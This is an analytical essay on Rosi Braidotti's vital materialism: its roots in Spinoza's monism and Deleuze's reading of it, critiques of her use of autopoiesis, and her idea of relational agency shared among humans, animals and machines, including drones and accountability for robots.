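# Rosi Braidotti's Spinozist monism and vital materialism as the basis of relational agency

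## What does Spinoza's monism say, and how did Deleuze read it?

Rosi Braidotti is a feminist philosopher who retired from Utrecht University in 2022. She holds that there is a single, self-organising matter, and that humans, animals and technologies are variations within it. On this basis, she argues that agency, the power to act, arises in relations among all three and does not belong to humans alone. Four of the books listed in *Rosi Braidotti today*, a short profile on her website, are relevant here: *Metamorphoses* (2002), *Transpositions* (2006), *The Posthuman* (2013) and *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019).

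Braidotti starts from monism, the view that reality is fundamentally one thing. She takes it from the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677), largely as the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995) read him. Deleuze's reading differs from Spinoza's own text in places, and some of those differences matter a good deal.

### One substance

Spinoza was answering René Descartes, who defined a substance as a thing that depends on no other thing for its existence. Strictly, only God meets that definition. Descartes therefore allowed a looser sense, in which a created thing counts as a substance if it depends on God alone. Two kinds of thing qualified: minds, which think, and bodies, which are "extended", meaning they take up space. Spinoza rejected the looser sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Physical Theory* explains. If a substance must be independent, nothing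 that needs an outside cause can be one.

Spinoza presented his monism in the *Ethics* (1677), which is laid out like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. (Scholars write "1p14" for proposition 14 of part 1.) He defines a substance as something that exists in itself and can be conceived without the concept of anything else. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as constituting a substance's essence. A mode is a modification of substance, related to it roughly as a wrinkle is to a rug. He defines God as a substance with infinite attributes.

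Spinoza argues that there is only one substance (1p14). No two substances can share an attribute (1p5), and God, who has every attribute, necessarily exists (1p11). Any second substance would need some attribute and would therefore share it with God, which is impossible. So God is the only substance, and everything else is a mode of God. Spinoza also calls this substance Nature. His God neither designs the world nor stands outside it, a position called immanence.

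Spinoza's argument for monism is weakest at 1p5, which says that two substances cannot share an attribute. He reasons that two substances would have to differ either in their modes or in their attributes. Modes cannot distinguish them, because a substance is prior to its modes, and if their attributes differ, then they do not share one. But two substances might share one attribute and differ in another. The proof of monism at 1p14 has to exclude such a case, in which God has all the attributes and a lesser substance has only one. Anyone who builds on Spinoza without repairing this step is assuming monism, even though the geometrical layout makes it look proved.

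Human beings know two of the attributes, thought and extension. In Spinoza's example, a circle in nature and the idea of that circle are one thing under two descriptions. Ideas follow from ideas in the same order in which bodies follow from bodies, because there is only one order (2p7). A body cannot make a mind think, and a mind cannot make a body move (3p2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022) gives the example of someone shaking a fist, whose menacing intention does not, on Spinoza's view, explain the movement of the arm. This is because substance is by definition self-sufficient, so each attribute, which belongs to its essence, must be conceivable without any other (1p10), and Spinoza admits no cause that is unintelligible in principle.

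Spinoza's one substance is both extended and thinking, and neither description comes first, so it is not matter. Braidotti's one matter is therefore a wider notion than Spinoza's extension.

For Spinoza, a human mind is God's idea of a human body. Since God has an idea of everything, he concludes in the note to 2p13 that all individuals are animate, though in different degrees. A mind can perceive more at once if its body can do and undergo more at once, and it understands more distinctly if its body's actions depend more on that body alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Spinoza's philosophy of mind, the philosopher Margaret Wilson gave the classic statement of the worries about this view. The worries are that Spinoza may be unable to explain human reason and self-consciousness if he gives minds even to plants and minerals, and that it is odd to identify a person's mind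 with somebody else's idea. In the note to 2p13, Spinoza also writes of "the superiority of one mind over others", so he did not consider all individuals equal, though he held that they all have minds.

### Bodies, striving and power

Spinoza holds that there is only one substance, so bodies differ from one another in motion and rest, speed and slowness, rather than in substance. Several bodies make up one individual when their movements keep a fixed ratio to one another. While the ratio holds, new parts can replace old ones and the individual can grow or move around without becoming a different thing. Individuals combine into larger individuals, up to the whole of nature, which is one individual with endlessly varying parts. A human body is somewhere in the middle of this series and needs many other bodies to keep regenerating it.

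Spinoza distinguishes bodies by their motion, but motion seems to require a body that moves, and he knew his account had this gap. Late in life he wrote to Tschirnhaus that Descartes's notion of extension could not account for the variety of things, but he died before he had worked out his own answer. Later readers have tried to supply one. Jonathan Bennett suggested that a body is a travelling pattern in a field, as a thaw moves across a landscape although no object moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Spinoza's physics objects that a thaw needs ice, which is a body.

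*Conatus*, or striving, holds an individual together over time. Spinoza argues that a thing's own nature never contains what would destroy it, so destruction always comes from outside (3p4). Everything therefore strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being (3p6), and this striving is the thing's actual essence (3p7). This applies to a stone as much as to a person, and the striving involves no purpose. People judge things good because they strive for them, not the other way round (3p9, note).

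Going from "nothing destroys itself" to "everything strives" is a large step, since a thing might simply continue until something stops it. Spinoza clearly meant more than continuing, because he speaks throughout of a body's power of acting, which other bodies raise or lower. An affect ("emotion" in the older English translation) is such a rise or fall together with the idea of it. A person acts when an effect follows from their own nature alone and can be understood through it alone, and is acted on when they are only part of the cause. Acting in this sense does not require free will. Spinoza says a drunk man believes he talks freely because he knows what he is doing but not why.

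Spinoza uses two Latin words for power, *potentia* for the capacity to act and *potestas* for authority or constraint over others. Rocha (2021), in *Spinozist Moments in Deleuze*, admits that scholars disagree about how consistently Spinoza separates them, but maintains that *potentia* is the basis of *potestas* and never the reverse. *Potentia* is always being exercised, unlike Aristotle's potentiality, which can go unexercised. In politics, this means that each being has as much right as it has power, the fool no less than the wise man. Rocha quotes Étienne Balibar, who denies that this amounts to "might is right" and argues that Spinoza wanted to describe how rights work, not justify them.

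### What Deleuze changed

Deleuze published two books on Spinoza, *Expressionism in Philosophy: Spinoza* in 1968 and the shorter *Spinoza: Practical Philosophy*, which he enlarged in 1981. In the first, he centred Spinoza's system on the verb "express", which Spinoza uses without defining. Attributes "express" the essence of substance, and particular things "express" God's power. Nail (2008), in *Expression, Immanence and Constructivism*, explains that Deleuze treats expression as a relation of three terms, in which substance expresses itself, attributes are the expressions, and essence is what they express. This lets Deleuze answer the old puzzle of how an indivisible substance can have many distinct attributes, because things can be distinct in kind without being several in number. Nail compares this to the well-known drawing that can be seen as a young woman or an old one, where the same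 lines form two complete images.

Expression also means that substance causes things in the same sense in which it causes itself, and that it remains in what it produces. Deleuze calls this view univocity, because "being" has the same sense whether it is said of God or of an insect.

Deleuze's next change goes against Spinoza's text. For Spinoza, substance comes before its modes (1p1), and he criticises philosophers who begin with the objects of the senses and get to God last (2p10, note). In *Difference and Repetition*, also from 1968, Deleuze objected that this leaves substance independent while the modes depend on it, and he required that substance "be said of the modes and only of the modes". Nail dates the reversal to that book. Jimenez (2022), in *Expressionism, Univocity, and Sense*, finds it already in the Spinoza book, because Deleuze told his translator some twenty years later that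 he had hoped to make substance turn on finite modes. Such a late remark is weak evidence of what the book argues. Deleuze openly presents the reversal as a correction of Spinoza in *Difference and Repetition*. He is less open in his books on Spinoza, where Gillian Howie, whom Jimenez cites, complains that his voice colonises Spinoza's.

Jimenez generously defends Deleuze's infidelity to Spinoza as a higher kind of fidelity. The bigger problem is that Spinoza's proof that there is only one substance (Ethics 1p14) starts from the nature of substance. A philosopher who puts the modes first, as Deleuze does, cannot rely on that proof and needs another reason to think that all the modes belong to one thing.

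When modes come first, the interesting question becomes what a particular body can do. In *Spinoza And Us*, a talk he later reworked for *Practical Philosophy*, Deleuze (1977) starts from the middle of the system, with the single Nature that all bodies share, which he calls the plane of immanence. He defines a body on this plane by the speeds and slownesses of its particles and by its power to affect and be affected, and treats its form and organs as secondary.

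Deleuze's best-known example is that a plough horse is closer to an ox than to a racehorse. The two horses belong together by form and descent, but Deleuze compares animals by their affects, meaning what they can do and what can happen to them. His model is Little Hans, the boy in one of Freud's case histories, who watched a draught horse in the street that was proud, wore blinkers, pulled a heavy load, fell down, was whipped and made a noise with its legs. Much of this would also fit an ox pulling a plough, but little of it fits a racehorse, which carries a light rider very fast for a few minutes.

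Deleuze credits the *Ethics* with a very important proposition that a plough horse differs more from a racehorse than from an ox, but none of the book's propositions is about horses. The idea broadly fits Spinoza's physics, which distinguishes bodies by their motion and rest. However, it proves less than Deleuze suggests, because the comparison depends on which affects are listed. The two horses can breed with each other and catch most of the same diseases, and the plough horse shares neither trait with the ox. Deleuze's list comes from the work that people make the animals do. He could accept this, since he thinks that a body's affects depend on the arrangement, or "assemblage", it enters. The example would then describe the farm as much as the horse, which makes it useful for an account of relational agency, in which the power to act arises between things.

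Deleuze adds a simpler animal, the tick, from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. The tick has three affects: it climbs towards light, drops when it smells a mammal, and looks for the warm, hairless patch where it can feed. Nothing else in the forest affects it. With human beings, nobody knows the affects in advance, and people discover them by experimenting and by meeting things that agree or disagree with them. Deleuze reads the story of Adam and the apple as one such meeting, in which the apple poisons Adam. He also holds that the plane of immanence does not divide the natural from the artificial, and he counts a sound, an idea or a social group as a body.

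In his 1980–81 seminar, Deleuze went further and read Spinoza as describing a world without hierarchy, in which all beings are equal as modes. The editors' summary from Purdue University (2017) connects this reading with his contrast between ethics and morality, in which morality ranks values. The reading is hard to reconcile with the note to 2p13 of the *Ethics*, since Spinoza's modes are equal in that none of them is a substance but unequal in almost every other respect.

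### The French return and Hegel's objection

Like Deleuze, Martial Gueroult, Alexandre Matheron and Bernard Rousset published new interpretations of Spinoza in the late 1960s. Before then, Rocha reports, French commentators had written almost nothing about Spinoza's politics. The interest began before the uprising of May 1968. In her review of Pierre Macherey's *Hegel or Spinoza*, Caroline Williams writes that the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser founded a "Groupe Spinoza" in 1966, with Macherey and Alain Badiou among its members.

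Althusser gave his reasons later, in *Essays in Self-Criticism* (1976). Critics had called his circle structuralist, and he replied that its members had been Spinozists. Marx had borrowed his dialectic from Hegel, and Althusser wanted to know which part of it a materialist had to reject. Comparing Hegel with Spinoza showed him that it was the idea that history has a goal and a subject that realises itself by reaching it. Spinoza treats both the goal and the subject as illusions and explains how people come to believe in them. Spinoza also offered a model of how a whole can act on its parts without standing above them. In Italy, Antonio Negri's *The Savage Anomaly* (1981) turned the distinction between *potentia* and *potestas* into a political one between the power of the many and the command of the state.

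All these readers had to deal with what Hegel had said about Spinoza. According to the abstract of *La recepción francesa de Hegel en las postrimerías del S.XX*, Hegel thought that philosophy must begin with Spinoza's substance but cannot stay there, because substance lacks the freedom of a subject. In Williams's account, his argument rests on the formula that all determination is negation, which means that to be one definite thing is to exclude being others. Spinoza accepts this for finite modes, but he writes that an absolutely infinite being "involves no negation". Hegel holds that things develop by meeting what they are not and absorbing the opposition into something richer, a step he calls the negation of the negation. A substance that contains no negation cannot take this step, so for Hegel it stays motionless and lifeless.

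Macherey replied in 1979 that Hegel had treated substance as something behind its modes and then asked how it could reach them. On Macherey's reading, substance is nothing other than the act of expressing itself in its modes, so it is productive from the start and needs no negation to make it so. Deleuze replied that things can differ without negation. Thought and extension are distinct, but each is wholly positive, and neither is defined by negating the other. Modes differ in their degree of power. In Deleuze's view, opposition is only one kind of difference, and Hegel mistook it for the general case. *Is it simple to be a Spinozist in philosophy?*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, lists "difference without negation" among the concepts missing from Althusser's Spinoza.

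This answers the charge that substance is inert, at least if we grant that substance is nothing apart from its modes, though 1p1 makes that harder to grant than Macherey allows. It deals less well with conflict. Spinoza holds that contrary things can destroy one another (3p5), but he thinks the threat to a thing always comes from outside it, whereas a Marxist wants to find contradiction inside a society. A Spinozist can answer that a society is a composite body whose members may well conflict, but Althusser did not think that was enough. "You cannot find in Spinoza what Hegel gave to Marx: contradiction", he wrote, and he blamed its absence for his early theory of ideology, which had left out the class struggle.

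## How does Braidotti argue that matter organises itself?

Braidotti makes her main argument for self-organising matter in the second chapter of *The Posthuman* (2013). She defends the Spinozist part of it again in *Anthropos Redux* (2016), an essay on monism and the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet. In both works she wants a theory of the subject, the self that acts and answers for its actions, that does not put humanity at the centre of the world. She thinks this requires a different theory of matter. The core of the argument takes up about a page of *The Posthuman* and has four steps:

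1. Matter is one. Minds and bodies, or humans and the world, are not two kinds of thing.
2. Living matter organises itself, as molecular biology has shown.
3. Matter is relational. Whatever organises itself also has connections to many surroundings, social and psychological as well as ecological.
4. So intelligence and vitality belong to all living matter, and not only to the human self.

Braidotti concludes that the human subject is an "expanded relational self" that includes non-human elements.

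### Where the steps come from

Braidotti takes the claim that matter is one from Spinoza, although his proof was about substance, not matter. She credits his French readers with the next step, because their monism allowed them to "define matter as vital and self-organizing", and a definition needs no evidence from biology. In the introduction to *The Posthuman*, she likewise calls the self-organising structure of living matter an assumption, and Braidotti (2022) still writes that her materialism "assumes" it. But when she sets out the argument, she writes that we have learned from molecular biology that matter is self-organised, or "autopoietic". This is a stronger claim, which biology could confirm or refute.

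The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s from the Greek for "self" and "making". They wanted to define living things without listing features such as growth or reproduction. They call a system autopoietic if it is a network of processes that make its own components, and those components keep the network going and form its boundary. In a cell, their standard example, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions going by holding the chemicals together. A car factory is "allopoietic" because it makes cars and relies on people to build and repair it. Braidotti notes that Varela meant the term only for biological organisms. The psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, Deleuze's co-author, later extended it to machines, and Braidotti follows him.

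Braidotti treats "self-organised" and "autopoietic" as synonyms, but the difference matters for her argument. Oily molecules in water form membranes on their own, and water vapour freezes into six-sided crystals. Plenty of lifeless matter can organise itself in this weak sense, but nobody would call a snowflake intelligent. Autopoiesis is much more demanding because the system has to make its own parts. Cells and organisms do this, but they account for a tiny share of the matter in the universe. Even then, the cell as a whole makes the parts, not the matter in it. A strand of DNA left alone in a test tube does nothing, and the atoms in a body are the same just before death and just after.

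The biology therefore supports a claim about living systems. Braidotti switches between "living matter" and "all matter" within a few pages, and in *Anthropos Redux* she extends the "smart" structure to manufactured matter, though neither Spinoza nor molecular biology justifies that extension.

Braidotti credits the claim that matter is relational to monistic philosophy. Monism alone does not imply this, because Parmenides also held that reality is one, and his One has no parts that could relate to anything. Spinoza's physics is a better source, because in it bodies depend on other bodies. Biology also supports the claim, since a cell dies without food. But a cell must also stay distinct from its surroundings to exchange anything with them. Braidotti says much more about the exchange than about the boundary, though both are part of autopoiesis.

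The step to intelligence is the least secure part of Braidotti's argument. She says matter is intelligent because "informational codes" drive it, presumably the genetic code above all. Maturana and Varela rejected this kind of explanation in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), arguing that codes and information belong to an observer's description of a cell, and that only physical processes are at work in the cell itself. Braidotti gave a different reason in an earlier article, *Between the No Longer and the Not Yet* (2002), where bodies are "intelligent matter" because they can affect and be affected. The conclusion is certainly true on that definition, but the definition is broad enough to include a billiard ball. Spinoza instead bases his claim that every individual has a mind on the attribute of thought.

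### Zoe and bios

In the same 2002 article, Braidotti introduced her name for this vitality, *zoe*. It is one of two Greek words for life, and she uses it for the animal life that humans share with all other living things. She uses the other, *bios*, for the intelligent, "discursive" life that Western thought has reserved for humans. She calls zoe "the poor half" of the couple. She argues that Christianity made bios holy and that philosophers took control over one's own life as the mark of the human, which left the mere unfolding of biology to animals, women and colonised peoples.

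The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben had already made the pair of words famous in *Homo Sacer*, where zoe is the bare life that a sovereign can expose to death. Braidotti instead treats zoe as a power. In 2002 she described it as something alien inside her, a force that "moves me without asking for my permission". Her examples included the way cancer cells multiply and the virus, which needs a host and so shows how far organisms depend on one another.

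Braidotti called the ethics that followed from this "bio-centered egalitarianism". She carried the idea through *Transpositions* (2006) and the chapter *The Politics of Life as Bios/Zoe* (2008), and by *The Posthuman* she was calling it "zoe-centred egalitarianism". There she defines zoe as "the dynamic, self-organizing structure of life itself", which cuts across species and reconnects them. She offers this egalitarianism as a reply to companies that patent genes and engineer animals. In her view, these companies have also stopped treating humans as special, but only to sell everything that lives.

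In a 2002 article, Braidotti wrote of zoe's "mindless self-duplicating capacity", although she also praised the immense intelligence of the non-human. In the later book she stresses self-organisation and intelligence. The earlier description is arguably more careful. A tumour is as much zoe as a child is, so whether something is generative does not determine whether it should be protected.

### Mind and body, nature and culture

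Braidotti uses monism to reject two dualisms, one of which is Descartes's division between mind and body. She opposes it with Spinoza's view that mind and body are one thing, which she sums up in a phrase from the Deleuze scholar John Marks, "the embodiment of the mind and the embrainment of the body". She finds support in the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who has argued that emotions and bodily states are part of how people think.

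The other dualism divides nature, which is given, from culture, which people make. Rejecting it leads Braidotti to break with social constructivism, which explains identities and institutions as products of society. She acknowledges what the approach has achieved. Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one showed that the position of women has a history, and that politics can therefore change it. But the approach depends on dividing nature from culture, and Braidotti thinks science and technology have blurred that division so much that it is no longer useful.

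Braidotti's examples are mostly animals. Dolly the sheep, a clone, had no parents in the usual sense. Researchers engineered the oncomouse, the first patented animal, to develop cancer. Breeders, vets and groomers have made the domestic dog about as much a social product as its owner. Braidotti also cites the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who argues that climate change has destroyed the distinction between natural and human history. She says that a theory that explains the subject entirely by society "disavows the ecological dimension".

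Braidotti also rejects a return to nature as a foundation. Deep ecologists, who value the earth for its own sake, also appeal to Spinoza, but she objects that they set a sacred nature against industrial society and so restore the division they meant to overcome. She places herself between deep ecology and social constructivism, and says only that she does not work "completely" within the latter. In a 2016 interview with the journal Amodern, she called the switch to Spinoza almost the essence of the difference between new materialists like herself and the branch of French theory that starts from language.

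Descartes's dualism is about what kinds of thing exist, whereas the distinction between nature and culture is about where a feature comes from, so an argument against one does not refute the other. Someone who thinks that there is only matter can still ask whether women earn less because of biology or because of law. Spinoza himself thinks that everything has natural causes, yet in chapter 4 of the *Theological-Political Treatise* he separates laws that follow from the nature of things from laws that people lay down. Dolly and the oncomouse show that many things are both given and made, which supports a continuum between nature and culture, but the two can still be distinguished as its ends.

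Braidotti seems to need the distinction herself. In *The Posthuman* she describes gender as a "historically contingent mechanism" that captures the body's many potentialities, which already separates what bodies can do from what history has done with them. Her position is more convincing as a correction to social constructivism than as a replacement for it.

### Why the dualisms matter politically

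Braidotti opposes dualism mainly because people who divide the world in two usually rank the halves. In *Anthropos Redux* she says that "difference" is not a neutral word, because being different from the standard has meant being "worth less-than". The standard is a man who is white, healthy, heterosexual and a full citizen, and everyone else counts as a deviation from him. In both the 2002 article and *The Posthuman*, she writes that women were never quite counted as fully human, so her own loyalty to the category is negotiable.

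*Posthuman Affirmative Business Ethics*, an article on human–animal relations, summarises how the philosopher Val Plumwood and other ecofeminists explain the ranking. The pairs mind and body, culture and nature, and masculine and feminine reinforce one another. In each pair, the first term stands for what is active and human and the second for what is passive, and people feel entitled to control what is passive. Whether matter organises itself should therefore matter to feminists, because if matter was never passive, likening women or animals to it does not justify ruling them.

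That removes one excuse for ranking, but monists can find others. Spinoza ranked minds by their power, and in the last chapter of his unfinished *Political Treatise* he excluded women from government because he thought them naturally weaker than men. Braidotti herself describes advanced capitalism as blurring the lines between the sexes, races and species while preserving or worsening inequalities of power. If she is right, blurring categories does not produce equality, and monism needs a separate ethical argument for it.

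Braidotti also redefines difference through what she calls "the principle of not-One". The principle fits her monism because it holds that there is one matter but no self-contained individual, since each subject results from its relations with others. People would then differ as variations with no original to measure them against. This idea of difference without negation comes from Deleuze.

### How much of this is Spinoza?

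For Spinoza, Braidotti writes, "matter is one, driven by the desire for self-expression and ontologically free". Most of that sentence needs qualifying.

Spinoza calls a thing free if it exists and acts from the necessity of its own nature alone. Nothing exists outside substance that could compel it, so substance is free in this sense, and Braidotti is partly right. But Spinoza denies that substance could have acted differently. The will is a necessary cause, not a free one (1p32), and things could not have come about in any other way or order (1p33). The German philosopher F. H. Jacobi (1743–1819) found this intolerable and, according to Crisis & Critique (2021), equated Spinoza's system with determinism and "anti-freedom".

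Particular things are less free still, because other things always determine them to act (1p28). Yet in *Anthropos Redux* Braidotti says the innermost essence of each is "the freedom to affect and be affected by others", and she identifies this with conatus. In the *Ethics* conatus is a thing's striving to persevere. Spinoza thinks it useful for a body to be open to many kinds of influence (4p38), but he does not call this freedom, and part 4 is largely about how people lose control of their lives to what affects them. Braidotti also wants an open future, with non-deterministic evolution and "virtual possibilities" that people can make actual, whereas Spinoza's universe has no unrealised possibilities.

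The word "desire" also does not fit Spinoza's substance. He defines desire as appetite together with awareness of it (3p9, note), and he insists that God, the one substance, has no goals, because a God who pursued a goal would lack something. "Self-expression" is Deleuze's theme more than Spinoza's.

The most serious problem with Braidotti's argument is that it uses "matter" in two senses. She needs it to mean extension so that she can draw on biology, and to mean the whole of substance so that she can call matter intelligent. But Spinoza keeps the attributes separate, so the way extended bodies organise themselves could not account for any thought. Substance as a whole already includes thought, so molecular biology is not needed to add it.

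Two critics have compared Braidotti with Spinoza at length. Thomas Abrams (2017), in *Braidotti, Spinoza and disability studies after the human*, reads the *Ethics* through Deleuze, as she does, but finds her project extremely different from Spinoza's. He argues that she overlooks Spinoza's "anti-subjective rationalism" because she is looking for a new kind of subject. He also warns disability scholars against her demand that philosophy drop every trace of "man", using phenomenology, the study of lived experience, as his example.

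Abrams is right about her aim. Braidotti insists that "one needs at least some subject position", because somebody has to be accountable, whereas Spinoza explains human beings as he would explain lines and planes. She can fairly reply that her subject has no sovereign will and is much closer to a Spinozist mode than a Cartesian mind. The word "rationalism" is also open to dispute. In *Reading Spinoza Now* (2025), Braidotti and the Spinoza scholar Genevieve Lloyd discuss whether it suits a philosopher who ties reason so closely to imagination and emotion. But Spinoza holds that people become freer by understanding why things are necessary. Braidotti, who in 2002 wondered whether consciousness was any better than the howling of wolves, gives understanding a smaller role.

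Silke Panse (2022) criticises Braidotti more harshly in *There are no extinctions in relations without bodies*, an essay in the art-research journal PARSE. She argues that Braidotti keeps Spinoza's single substance and renames it matter, but loses the individual bodies within it. For Spinoza, bodies have their own natures and can be destroyed only by something outside them. Panse argues that if everything is part of one expanded self, nothing is outside it, so we cannot say who violated whom. Without bodies, there are also no affects. She is most concerned about extinction. A species can die out but matter cannot, so in her view a philosophy that recognises only matter and relations cannot account for that loss.

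This goes too far as a description of Braidotti. In the 2002 article she defines a body as a slice of forces with its own qualities, speed and capacity to be affected, and in *Anthropos Redux* she speaks of "individuated entities" and asks how much a body can take. But she gives no test for where one body stops and the next begins. Spinoza used the fixed ratio of motion among a body's parts, and Maturana and Varela used the boundary that a cell makes for itself. Panse's objection would be much weaker if Braidotti had used either test.

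### What the update still owes Spinoza

Braidotti could answer most of these complaints by saying she never promised a faithful reading. In *The Posthuman* she proposes "an updated brand of Spinozism", and in *Anthropos Redux* she writes that Spinoza's emphasis on the unity of matter "needs to be updated" with an account of technology and self-organisation. She titled a 2022 article *Memoires of an Aspiring Spinozist*. Philosophers often revise their predecessors, as Spinoza revised Descartes.

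An update of Spinoza can drop his conclusions, but it then needs other support for whatever depended on them. His case for monism depended on his definitions of substance and attribute, and Braidotti uses neither. The science she cites cannot establish monism in their place. Living things share a chemistry and a common ancestry, which shows that they consist of the same kind of stuff but not that they are one thing, just as two loaves made from the same flour are still two loaves. Her theory could perhaps manage with this weaker unity, since kinship and mutual dependence are enough to show that humans are part of nature, and most of her politics needs little more. However, it would no longer be Spinoza's monism.

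She also needs an account of causes. Spinoza can explain the world without a designer because everything follows necessarily from the nature of substance. Braidotti rejects both the designer and the necessity, and says that matter organises itself. Biologists can explain how a cell organises itself by naming the reactions that build its membrane and the enzymes that drive them, but Braidotti offers no comparable mechanism for matter in general.

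## How can agency be shared among humans, animals and machines?

Braidotti uses affect to explain how matter can have agency. Every body has some power to affect other bodies and to be affected by them. If acting means using that power, then everything acts to some degree: a stone hardly at all, a tick somewhat more, and a person a great deal. Nothing needs a rational will to act in this sense. This agency is relational because what a body can do depends on its connections, so some of its power belongs to the arrangement it is part of.

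Philosophers of action usually define agency more narrowly than Braidotti does. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson imagines flipping a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerting a prowler. Flipping the switch is an action because he does it for a reason. He wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Alerting the prowler counts as something he did only because it was the same event as flipping the switch. On this view, the switch and the wiring do not act because they have no wants or beliefs. On Braidotti's account, they do act to a small degree, and we can ask how much each contributed.

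The relational account explains results well. When a light fails, for example, the wiring matters more than anyone's intentions. But the account does not obviously distinguish what someone means to do from what they do unintentionally, and this difference matters a great deal when people assign blame. In Davidson's example, he means to light a room but also alerts a prowler without meaning to.

Spinoza's definitions partly support Braidotti. In his strict sense, someone who is only one of several causes is acted on, so everyone who shares in causing an effect would be passive. However, in definition 7 of part 2 of the *Ethics*, he counts individuals who together cause one effect as one thing, to that extent. A ploughman, a horse and a plough are therefore one thing while they cut a furrow. The whole team is then the agent, but it does not follow that the plough is an agent by itself.

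### The expanded relational self

In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti describes the subject as an assemblage that includes non-human agents, among them "our genetic neighbours the animals and the earth as a whole". She concludes that subjectivity does not belong to humans alone or depend on a reason that stands above nature. She agrees with the literary scholar Katherine Hayles that being a subject need not coincide with conscious agency.

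One of Braidotti's examples of modern warfare shows what this might mean. In October 2011, French jets and an American Predator drone bombed the convoy of Muammar Gaddafi, the deposed Libyan leader, shortly before rebels killed him. The drone had taken off from Sicily, and its operator worked from a base outside Las Vegas. Braidotti asks whether such a person is still a "pilot". He saw through the drone's camera and attacked by remote control, so an account that mentioned only him would leave out most of what made the attack possible.

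But a self can depend on something without containing it. The operator needed the satellite link, but the link was not part of him, because it stayed behind when he went home. Braidotti moves between the modest claim that relations form the subject and the bolder claim that the subject includes whatever it is related to. In her Tanner Lectures, *Posthuman, All Too Human*, Braidotti (2017) stays close to the modest claim, describing the posthuman subject as an embodied entity that has relations with human and non-human agents. That claim is easier to defend and is enough to reject the idea of a self-made individual.

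### Animals

Braidotti repeats Jorge Luis Borges's joke that there are three groups of animals: those we watch television with, those we eat and those we are scared of. She thinks people define each group by its use to them. She describes working animals as a "zoo-proletariat" that has existed since antiquity.

In her zoe-centred egalitarianism, Braidotti values the life in every species for itself. She also treats the relation between humans and animals as part of what makes each what it is. Living together, for instance, has shaped people as well as dogs.

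Braidotti argues against extending human rights to animals as a way to make them equal to humans. She argues that this keeps the division between human and animal in place, because humans remain the standard and generously let others in, and that it ignores what is specific to each animal. She groups the philosophers Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum with the primatologist Frans de Waal as thinkers who have stopped putting humans at the centre but have kept humanist values.

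This is unfair, at least to Singer. Braidotti writes that he defends the "moral rationalism of animals", but his argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975) depends on their capacity to suffer. A pig does not have to resemble a person in any other way for its pain to count. His criterion also yields decisions, which hers often does not. For example, Braidotti feels kinship with the cancer-prone oncomouse and says that she owes as much to such animals as to humanist ideals, but she does not say whether laboratories should stop using them. If the mouse's life and the patient's life both have value in themselves, we still need a way to choose between them.

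In the first note to proposition 37 of part 4 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that a law against slaughtering animals would be based more on superstition and "womanish" pity than on sound reason. He does not deny that animals feel, but he argues that reason teaches people to unite with those whose nature agrees with their own, and that the natures and emotions of animals differ from ours. Because he equates right with power, he also holds that humans have far more right over animals than animals have over humans, and he concludes that we may use them as we please.

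Braidotti can answer half of this objection. If we compare bodies by their affects, as Deleuze does, agreement in nature is a matter of degree, and a farmer may have more in common with her horse than with a distant stranger. A Spinozist who knew some ecology could add that people harm themselves when they ruin other species, but this argument protects animals only as far as doing so benefits humans. Braidotti has more difficulty with the claim that right extends as far as power, because human power over animals has grown enormously since Spinoza's time.

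The equality Braidotti appeals for cannot be complete. She admits that it requires "a modicum of goodwill on the part of the dominant party", meaning humans, and that the crisis places a special burden on our species because we caused it. Goodwill can be asked of humans but not of ticks, because humans can consider reasons and change their habits. Those abilities are much of what the narrower account of agency was meant to capture.

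### Machines that other people build

Most of *The Posthuman* attributes self-organisation to living matter, so machines need a separate argument. Braidotti takes it from Guattari, who extends autopoiesis to machines. In her account of his view, machines are intelligent and generative. They develop through "generations", have their own relation to time, and contain possibilities that have not yet unfolded. She calls this "machinic autopoiesis".

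A welding robot, like Maturana and Varela's car factory, relies on people to build and repair it, so by their definition it is not autopoietic.

Robots are not autopoietic just because each generation descends from the last, since engineers do the copying. Braidotti might reply that viruses, which she counts as zoe, also rely on something else to copy them. But viruses do not make their own components either, so they fail the same definition. If autopoiesis included everything that something else reproduces, it would also include texts that people copy, such as chain letters.

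Self-organisation makes more sense when applied to a larger system. Mines, power stations, factories, software and millions of workers together form a system that keeps replacing its own parts. This fits relational agency well, but the self-maintenance then belongs to an economy rather than to the robot. Calling the robot self-organising also hides the people who keep it running. Braidotti should not want to hide them, since she says that today's cyborgs include the "underpaid, digital proletariat" as well as jet pilots and film stars.

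Software that improves without supervision would be a better candidate than a robot arm. In *Humanism strikes back* (AI and Society, 2025), Cadman, Tanner and Pang argue that posthumanists have been too quick to welcome generative AI because it unsettles humanist ideas. They hold that "technical self-development", which proceeds without human supervision, is distinct from "post-dualist self-development" and differs in kind from other forms of material agency. Posthumanists who ignore the difference may promote technologies that extend the human-centred outlook they oppose.

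If all matter organises itself, a program that rewrites its own code and a fern that unrolls in spring are two cases of one process. This is awkward for a monist, because regulators and anyone trying to predict what the program will do have good reason to treat the two differently. Braidotti could say that they differ in degree, but she would then need to say in what respect.

Writing in 2013, Braidotti expected autonomous machines to make life-or-death decisions "and thus assume agency". But she rejected the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that technologies have a kind of moral intentionality, insisting that technology is "normatively neutral". These positions are compatible if agency means only the power to produce effects. A drone could then be an agent without knowing right from wrong, but somebody else would have to supply the moral judgement.

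### Who answers for what happens?

Braidotti found a practical version of this problem in a 2012 issue of The Economist. The magazine expected people to work increasingly "on the loop", monitoring robots, instead of "in the loop", controlling them. It called for laws to settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when a machine goes wrong, and for detailed logs so that people could explain the machine's decisions. Braidotti welcomed the proposal because it did not start from one human individual as the main subject. Yet the four parties that could be blamed are all people or companies, so the proposal spread agency around without making the robot liable.

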